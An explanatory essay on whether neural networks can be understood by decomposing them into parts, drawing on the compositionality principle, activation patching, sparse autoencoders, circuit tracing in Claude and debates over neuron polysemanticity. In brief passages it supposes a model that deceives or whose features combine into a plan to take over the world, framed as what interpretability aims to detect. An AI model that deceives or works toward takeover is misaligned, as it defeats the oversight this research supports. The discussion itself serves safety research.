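# Whether Neural Networks Can Be Understood by Breaking Them into Parts

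## What it means to decompose a network, and what compositionality requires

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. They split a network's computation into parts, say what each part does, and check by experiment that the parts together account for the behaviour. They have to work backwards because developers design the training process that sets a network's internal numbers, rather than writing its inner workings by hand. The method assumes a form of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Philosophers and linguists first worked out this principle for sentences. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks satisfy it, and about how much compositionality an explanation needs.

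### Neurons, layers, features and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small ones, called neurons or units. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The result is the neuron's activation. Perhaps the most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, and so is the activation after ReLU. With a bias of −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the activation zero.

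Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. One half of a head's computation determines how much weight each earlier word gets, and the other determines what information the head moves.

A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a single neuron, or a direction in that space, that researchers take to stand for some property of the input, such as a vertical edge in a picture or positive sentiment in a review. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use the word for the property itself, and that this causes confusion. Philosophers distinguish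 the vehicle (the thing inside the system) from the content (what it represents). The distinction matters here because a network's vehicles could be neatly separated even if their contents are not.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. For example, a made-up circuit, much simpler than real ones, might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the mixture of the two words into a high score for "Prize".

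### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, divides the work of understanding a network into three steps: decomposing it into components, describing the components, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, the researcher revises either the description or the decomposition.

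Neural networks are hard to decompose because the parts their architecture supplies make poor units. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in activation space. They commonly look for these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The usual reason for looking at directions is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

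A description of a component can cover what makes it activate, what effects its activation has, or preferably both. The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate the component most strongly and look for what they have in common, but this can easily mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The method also tends to produce plausible interpretations of arbitrarily chosen directions.

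Descriptions of components therefore need to be validated, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A good description should let a researcher predict how strongly the component will activate on new inputs, or what will happen downstream if someone removes it. A stricter test is to build a substitute from the description. One team replaced the parts of a curve detector in an image network with simple components written by hand from their account of how the detector worked.

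### Ablation and activation patching

Most of this testing uses two kinds of intervention. In ablation, a researcher switches a part off or fixes its value and watches what changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Mean ablation is slightly more principled because zero has no special status as an activation.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run of the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen set of activations with the saved ones, and records how the scores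 for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this layer by layer shows where information about the landmark affects the answer. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment does not pick out components that deal with English or with the fact that the sentence states a location, whereas an ablation would affect those components too.

Copying activations from one run to another tests different things depending on the direction. Suppose the model shows the behaviour of interest on a "clean" prompt but not on a "corrupted" variant. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give different answers. In the first, component C switches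 on only if A and B are both on. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. In the second, C needs only one of A and B, so restoring A is enough to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it. A follows the same rule in both circuits, but the result of testing it depends on the state of B.

Language models contain real either-or cases. When researchers ablate certain attention heads that supply a name in a sentence, other heads that normally play no part in the task partly replace them. In one measurement, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only 30% of the original component's contribution. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing either how the prompt was corrupted or how success was measured could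 change the conclusions about which components mattered. Patching results also hold only for the kind of prompts used to produce them.

### The compositionality principle

The principle behind this workflow comes from the study of language. It is often named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, but *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) says that Frege never explicitly formulated it. Rudolf Carnap, a former student of Frege's, was the first philosopher to do so. The main argument for the principle is that people understand sentences they have never met before. If word meanings and grammar fix the meaning of a sentence, then knowing them is enough to understand a new one.

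The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the mathematical version, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague. Let F be a grammatical rule that builds a complex expression out of simpler expressions e₁, …, eₖ, and let m be the function that assigns each expression its meaning. The language is compositional if, for every such rule F, there is a function G such that

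m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

In "Caesar conquered Gaul", F joins a name to a verb phrase. One can take the name to mean a man and the verb phrase to mean the set of people who conquered Gaul. G then yields "true" if the man belongs to the set. The formula does not allow G to change from sentence to sentence, so the same G must apply to "Cicero conquered Gaul", where it yields "false".

Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, notes that people always understand the principle of compositionality with a tacit "that's all" clause, so that only the parts of an expression and the way they are combined determine its meaning. So in a compositional language, earlier remarks in a conversation or the speaker's intentions cannot directly affect what a sentence means (*Compositionality in Language*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

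But the formula alone constrains very little. In 1983 the computer scientist Theo Janssen proved that almost any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by replacing the grammatical rules. A decade later Wlodek Zadrozny obtained a similar result by keeping the strings of words and replacing the meanings with more elaborate ones, from which the old meanings can be recovered. Compositionality is a substantive claim only when something else limits what can count as a part and as a meaning. The same is true for networks, and much of the later argument depends on this.

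Russin and colleagues use a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates that form a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence. Both would behave identically on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, one must either look inside the speaker or teach the speaker a new name in one sentence and test whether the speaker understands it in sentences with the other predicates.

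In a network, components take the place of words, wiring takes the place of grammar, and m becomes the description a researcher attaches to each component. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. An account of the first speaker could be behaviourally faithful to the second and still be wrong about the second's internal steps. They require that a reader be able to rebuild each component's function from its description, with an error no larger than a stated tolerance ε. The tolerance depends on the chosen distance measure and inputs, so faithfulness is relative to what the reader cares about.

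### The context principle

Frege did explicitly state a different principle, which appears to conflict with compositionality. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he resolved to look for a word's meaning only through the sentences that contain it. Janssen notes that "Frege's principle" has come to refer to both ideas, and that many philosophers use it to mean this one.

How far the context principle conflicts with compositionality depends on how the principle is read. Stainton's *The Context Principle* distinguishes three readings. The mildest is methodological advice to find out what a word such as "one" means by looking at what it does in sentences such as "One apple fell", rather than just contemplating the word. A stronger reading says that sentences are the original source of meaning, and that words have meaning only through their role in sentences. The last is a psychological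 hypothesis that people can grasp a word's meaning only as part of grasping a sentence.

On the methodological reading, compositionality and the context principle do not conflict. Stainton describes them as two sides of one coin. Compositionality derives the meaning of the whole from the parts and the structure, and the context principle solves the same equation for one of the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly finds no conflict between compositionality and the claim that the meanings of all the sentences containing a word determine what the word means. Word meanings and sentence meanings can determine each other, provided that neither is claimed to explain the other.

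Patching fits the mild reading fairly well, because a researcher who patches an attention head learns about it from its contribution to a complete run of the model. But the result is usable only if the head contributes the same thing in every run. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that words are consistent in this way. He held that a word's meaning is its use, and that use varies so much with context that nobody could extract a single contribution the word makes to every sentence. He therefore rejected compositionality altogether. Someone who took the same view of attention heads would have to reject most descriptions of them.

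### Three claims about a network

"Neural networks are compositional" can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest sense of compositionality is that a network is a composition of functions. This is true by construction, since each layer is a function of the one before, but it is not useful. Even a complete list of the weights would satisfy Montague's formula. Gauderis and colleagues observe that any model fits a compositional framing, and that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial.

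A more substantial claim is that the network's mechanism splits into few enough and simple enough parts that describing them is shorter than describing the whole network. This could be false, because a network might have memorised its responses individually, like the speaker who memorised a hundred sentences, or its parts might interact so densely that describing them one at a time would be no shorter.

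The strongest claim is that those parts have fixed meanings, so a direction that represents the Colosseum in one prompt also represents it in other prompts. A mechanism can be simple without meeting this condition, because a few cleanly separable components could each represent different things in different contexts. In the terms that Williams and colleagues recommend, simplicity of mechanism concerns vehicles, while fixity of meaning concerns contents.

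Neural networks are compositions of functions, but researchers disagree about whether the parts are few and simple, and whether each part's meaning stays the same across contexts.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A very small network helps to keep these claims apart. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and it computes exclusive-or: the output is 1 if exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. The function has some historical importance, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the simplest type cannot compute it. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution with two hidden neurons:

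h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

The table lists every possible input, along with the output after two kinds of ablation of h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | y with h₂ set to 0 | y with h₂ set to its mean (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Switching x₁ on raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x₂ is 1. So x₁ has no single contribution to the output. This is context-sensitivity, the ordinary causal influence of a part's surroundings on what the part does.

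Yet each unit in the network follows a fixed rule. On these inputs, h₁ is the number of inputs that are on, h₂ is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. Switching x₁ on always adds 1 to h₁. If x₂ is already on, it also adds 1 to h₂, which lowers the output by 2, so the net effect is −1 instead of +1. Montague's formula therefore holds with one fixed G. A part's effect can vary with context even when the network is compositional, so a critic has to show that the rule varies, or that no short list of rules exists.

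Setting h₂ to zero changes the last output from 0 to 2 and leaves the first three rows unchanged. The network then computes x₁ + x₂, in which each input makes a fixed contribution. The neuron h₂ therefore accounts for the whole interaction between the inputs, but a researcher who tested only the first three rows would conclude that it did nothing. Mean ablation instead sets h₂ to 0.25, a value it never takes, so the output shifts on all four inputs, including the three where h₂ was already zero.

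Patching a single hidden unit in this network can produce an output that neither original run gives. The unpatched runs on (0, 1) and (1, 1) output 1 and 0. Patching h₂ from the first run into the second changes the second run's output to 2, and patching h₁ instead changes it to −1. The output matches the first run's only when both are patched. The separate effects, +2 and −1, add up to the correct total change of +1 because the network's last step is a weighted sum. If a ReLU followed that step, the network would still compute exclusive-or, but patching h₁ alone would have no effect, so the separate effects would add up to +2 instead of +1.

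The example shows that a context-sensitive network can have a simple mechanism. But its inputs don't represent anything, so "counts the inputs" describes that mechanism and explains little about meaning. Whether the directions inside a language model keep a fixed content is a separate and harder question.

### Where the positions part

The first of two challenges comes from context. *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026) argues that activation patching, dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) and circuit tracing all assume that internal representations have context-independent content, which a researcher can isolate and inspect. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025) starts from the premise that meaning is not an intrinsic, static property of an expression. This is a much stronger claim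 than the context-sensitivity in the table. If it also holds inside networks, components have no intrinsic, fixed meaning for a researcher to label.

The other challenge is that even if a good decomposition exists, investigators with limited time and computing power may be unable to find or confirm it. The exclusive-or table can be written out in full because it has only four rows, but the table for a network with a hundred on-off inputs would need about 10³⁰. Each intervention typically requires a new run of the model. Sharkey and colleagues say that testing every component of a large model may take too much computation, though faster approximations work well in practice.

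Defenders and critics of decomposition disagree on three questions. The first is whether a part that plays some role on tested inputs plays the same role on others. The second is whether a network has one correct decomposition or several that serve different purposes. Williams and colleagues think the field has assumed a single correct decomposition without much examination. The third is whether descriptions of the individual parts, taken together, account for what the network does.

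## The case that networks have parts with stable meanings

### The circuits programme

The most detailed early evidence for stable parts came from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that sorts photographs into categories. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied it neuron by neuron and, in places, weight by weight. In 2020 they proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

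One example is a neuron that detects cars. It has strong positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. A researcher can read these weights as a rule that windows above wheels make a car. This is close to Montague's formula, since the meaning of the car neuron follows from the meanings of the window and wheel detectors and the way the weights combine them.

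*Curve Detectors*, an article in the series, makes the programme's boldest claim about stability. It says that neurons that respond to curves at particular angles are "pure", meaning that they have no meaningful secondary function. The researchers sorted images by how strongly they activated a neuron, instead of looking only at the strongest examples. Weak activations came from edges and angles, which the researchers considered a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. They concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare.

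But some neurons in InceptionV1 responded to unrelated things. The best known, 4e:55, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If many neurons were like this, researchers could not explain a network by labelling its neurons. To keep the idea of features, they would have to look for them somewhere other than in individual neurons.

### Features as directions

The alternative was to look for features among directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties as directions. Olah traces the intuition behind it to a result about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". This works only if the step from male to female is about the same for royalty as for ordinary people,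 so the result is a small piece of evidence that a part can contribute the same thing in different settings.

In its simplest form, the hypothesis says that a layer's activations x are approximately a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number for how strong that feature is on the current input. Some features need more than one dimension. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Supporters of the hypothesis have mostly widened it to include such cases. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire describes the firm's work on the geometry of concepts as a generalisation of the hypothesis, not a rejection of it.

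### Superposition

If features are directions, a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store the features cat, car and boat. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, with cat at (1, 0), car at (−0.5, 0.87) and boat at (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the products. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

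| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for cat, car, boat | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and boat | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it can be recovered exactly. When two are present, they interfere and each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. How well this works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more will occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs. In this example, each of the three directions has a single meaning, although neither neuron does.

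Larger layers have room for many more features. A space with d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. If features lie along these directions, any two of them interfere only slightly.

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but it is not the only possible explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural way to do this with ReLU neurons is to approximate the identity

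xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

Some of the neurons will then respond to x + y, so they will activate when either number is large. These neurons have one meaning, the sum, but a researcher who varied one input at a time might conclude that they had two unrelated meanings. This could happen even though the network has no shortage of neurons. The post's author still expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real networks.

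### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing them in advance. This is hard because the same activations can be decomposed in many ways. In the example above, (1, 0) could mean one unit of cat, or it could mean two units of cat, one of car and one of boat, which add up to the same pair of numbers. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder to favor the description with the fewest total units.

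It has two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a long list of non-negative feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b). A decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ + c, where the directions d form the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large set of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. With the dictionary fixed to cat, car and boat, the penalty for describing (1, 0) as one unit of cat is λ, while the penalty for the longer description is 4λ.

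*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. It starts from a result in identifiability theory, which studies when evidence singles out one explanation. Under that theory's assumptions, a network trained to classify recovers the underlying features of its data up to a linear transformation. The features are all present but mixed together, as cat, car and boat are in two neurons. Sparse coding can unmix them under conditions given by compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. How far this applies to large language models depends on whether their data and training meet the assumptions.

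In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, but many of the dictionary's directions seemed to have one clear subject. A year later, the company trained a dictionary of 34 million features on one of its commercial Claude models. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. So both the inputs that activated the feature and its effects on Claude's output matched its label.

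Later work found problems with these dictionaries. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey for general readers, describes how a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text. Dictionaries also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Dictionaries for the same model differed in their features, and all of them left some of the activations unexplained. Sparse autoencoders can score well on common measures of interpretability even on an untrained network with random weights. A readable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network uses its features, and interventions like the one on the bridge feature are better evidence.

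### A circuit in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic extended the method from single features to whole computations. Its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Reasoning to the answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model could instead have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin.

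The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a network's layers of neurons compute instead of just rewriting their activations. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Even small models need many features. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* repeated the method on the twelve-layer GPT-2 Small and used 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total.

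They then ran the prompt and held fixed the weights that the attention heads gave to each earlier word. This made the direct influence of one feature on another a product of feature strengths and connection weights, so they could draw a graph of which features had contributed to which. They removed the minor contributions and grouped similar features by hand.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated a group of features related to Texas. Features for "capital" activated another group that made the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups raised the score for "Austin". A weaker path also ran from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas, so the model used a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

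The graph describes the substitute rather than Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced them with California features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The California result is the most relevant to stable meaning. Features taken from one prompt had the expected effect in another, where they combined with the "capital" features already there. Gareth Evans's toy language was meant to illustrate this kind of recombination. But the two prompts were worded almost identically, so the experiment shows stability only over a narrow range. The researchers also said that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

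Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of the Anthropic team, says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that the team also found models often select words several tokens before producing them. A token is a word or piece of a word.

### The strong feature hypothesis

These results support the claim that networks represent many things as directions. Some plans for making AI safe depend on a stronger claim. A plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous works only if every variable in the computation is a direction and every direction has a meaning that a person can state. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, calls this the strong feature hypothesis and thinks it is probably false, but considers the weaker claim well supported.

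One reason is that a longer list of features can be a worse description of the model. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A large dictionary could replace these six with nine entries such as "red circle" and "blue square". The list would look more precise, but it would hide that the model combines colours with shapes. The two-neuron example has the same problem. When "cat" and "car" are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and describing it takes one unit of each feature, for a penalty of 2λ. A spare dictionary entry pointing in that direction would halve the penalty, so training can favour an entry for the combination even though the network stores only the parts.

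The researcher also doubts that a feature's meaning is the same everywhere. In small language models, certain dictionary features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. But the examples that activated these features most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. The researcher borrows from Wittgenstein to suggest that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be fixed. A defender of stable meanings could reply that the features had one broad role all along and that the strongest examples were misleading. Deciding between these readings would require intervening on the features in many kinds of sentence.

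Another objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. Some part of the program must record the choice, but possibly no part represents the reason for it, so even a complete list of AlphaZero's features could leave the reason out.

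These objections weaken guarantees about a model's behavior much more than they weaken discoveries. Even if the strong hypothesis is false, a researcher who finds a feature for deception has learned something, but failing to find one in a dictionary doesn't guarantee that the model won't deceive.

### Explanations inside networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the search for internal structure without assuming that every feature is a direction. They start from generalisation, a network's ability to do well on inputs it wasn't trained on. A network can generalise only by exploiting regularities in its training data. Regularities also make it possible to describe data briefly. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions, but a list of random numbers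 can't be shortened much.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises must therefore have learned some of the world's structure. This structure produces the network's answers, so an account of it explains why the network gave them. They call the ideal account the "ur-explanation", which describes the network's behaviour as computations over its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. On this view, researchers are trying to recover something that already exists, and they can be wrong about it.

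They also state when a pattern of activations counts as a representation, adapting three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must carry information about a property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it on the wrong input makes the network behave as if the property were present. The Texas and California features fit these conditions well. They are active in prompts about the corresponding places, suppressing the Texas features makes the answer wrong, and inserting the California features makes Claude treat Dallas as a Californian city.

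Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the claim that such representations are real by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. A network's success on new data would be similarly hard to explain if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world.

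The argument gives good reason to think there is something to find in networks, but less reason to think it comes in parts with stable meanings. A compressed computer file also exploits regularities, yet short stretches of it may mean nothing by themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use compressed files to show that brevity does not guarantee understanding. They acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms generalising networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Without this principle, they say, mechanistic interpretability is intractable.

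They also don't think researchers can find the ur-explanation without making assumptions of their own. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Like Gauderis and colleagues, they think how good an explanation is depends on what the reader needs.

### Cammarata's return to neurons

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which argues that he and others had given up on neurons too early. The newsletter thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes its central claim that superposition did not cause the polysemanticity in the early models. Cammarata instead blames ordinary and mostly fixable problems, including poor tools, badly trained networks and explanations that missed the point.

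His main example is the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. He looked again at the images that activated it and saw that they had a V shape in common. A cat's face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share, Head Topics reported in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

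The inputs that don't activate the neuron matter most here, because an ingenious observer can find something in common between almost any set of objects. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, unintentionally illustrates this with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all made in Italy. A label like "made in Italy" is of little use until it predicts something new. The label "V shape" does, because it correctly excludes the dobermann, which "animal faces and cars" would include.

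Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from its original meaning to related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Recursive generalization puts things together because the network treats them as similar, whereas superposition would put unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some strings of encoded text in web addresses, and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

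He has also stopped thinking of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them as controlling what passes through a region of the network. On this view, a good description of a neuron would include what it lets through and what it keeps out.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's figures, which come from audits of two language models, attracted even more attention than its examples. Commentators have compared the figures with a project that Cammarata helped start at OpenAI, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

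| | 2023 project | 2026 audit of GPT-2 XL | 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) |
| Criterion | A short explanation captures more than half the variance in activation | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Result | 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% | About 70% | About 90%, with a further 7% having two related jobs and 2–4% not yet understood |

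The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and measure different things, so they can't be read as a rise in the share of understandable neurons. Qwen3-32B is much larger and newer than GPT-2 XL. A neuron that responds positively to one subject and negatively to another could count as two clean poles, even though it is one neuron with two meanings.

The most important difference is the criterion, as the two figures for GPT-2 XL show, since both describe the same network. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain a rise from 1.7% to 70%. Better tools must explain some of the rise, since GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. But the 2023 project tested whether a short text could predict a neuron's activations, while the new audit tests whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron could easily pass the second test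 and fail the first, for instance if "V shape" correctly described its theme but didn't explain most of the variation in its activation. The 2023 result also depended heavily on the threshold. OpenAI's announcement reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total.

There are harder tests than predicting activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons GPT-4 had explained activated on all text that referred to the stated concept and on no other text, and whether changing a neuron's activation changed how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. A similar check on the neurons that passed the 2026 audits would show how much researchers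 learn about what a neuron does from knowing that it has "one main job".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The disagreement is partly about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies five standards that researchers use for a single meaning: a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the "iy" neuron responds to a set of inputs that makes sense once one knows its history, but using it to detect "iy" would produce false alarms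 on "do it yourself".

There is some evidence against Cammarata on the last of those standards. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 split some of its polysemantic neurons into components with more unified meanings. Experiments with human subjects also suggest that dictionary features are a better basis than neurons for interpreting image networks. A neuron with several related branches might also split neatly, so neither finding rules out recursive generalization. But both suggest that neurons are not always the best units, even when they are readable.

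Nanda also objects that, even if every neuron had a perfectly clear meaning, one that detects pointed objects could combine with one that represents socks as part of a plan to take over the world. Cammarata is more hopeful about combinations. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be, and suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He calls the idea that this might be most of what researchers need highly speculative.

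In the exclusive-or network, labels for the hidden neurons are not enough to determine the output. If the final weight on the second hidden neuron were +2 instead of −2, the hidden neurons would still count the active inputs and detect when both are on, but the output for two active inputs would be 4 instead of 0.

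## The case that meaning is made in context and belongs to no part

Cammarata and his critics agree that parts of a network have meanings, but disagree about which parts have clear ones. Christopher Agostino and colleagues question whether parts have meanings at all. In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* and *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, they argue that interpretation produces meaning instead of retrieving it. If they are right, no direction in a language model means "bat, the animal" until the model interprets a sentence. Their main evidence comes from a test borrowed from quantum physics.

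### Meaning as the result of interpretation

The idea goes back at least to the fifth-century Indian grammarian Bhartṛhari, who held that a listener grasps a sentence's meaning whole, in a flash, before analyzing its parts. The rival Mīmāṃsā and Nyāya schools replied that the whole contains nothing that isn't already in the parts.

Agostino's team thinks people implicitly side with those schools when they make common complaints about language models. Someone who calls an output a hallucination, or says that a malicious prompt has manipulated a model, assumes that the text had an established meaning which the model should have retrieved. The argument is more convincing for ambiguous instructions than for hallucinations, because a model that gives the wrong year for a battle is wrong on any reasonable reading of the question.

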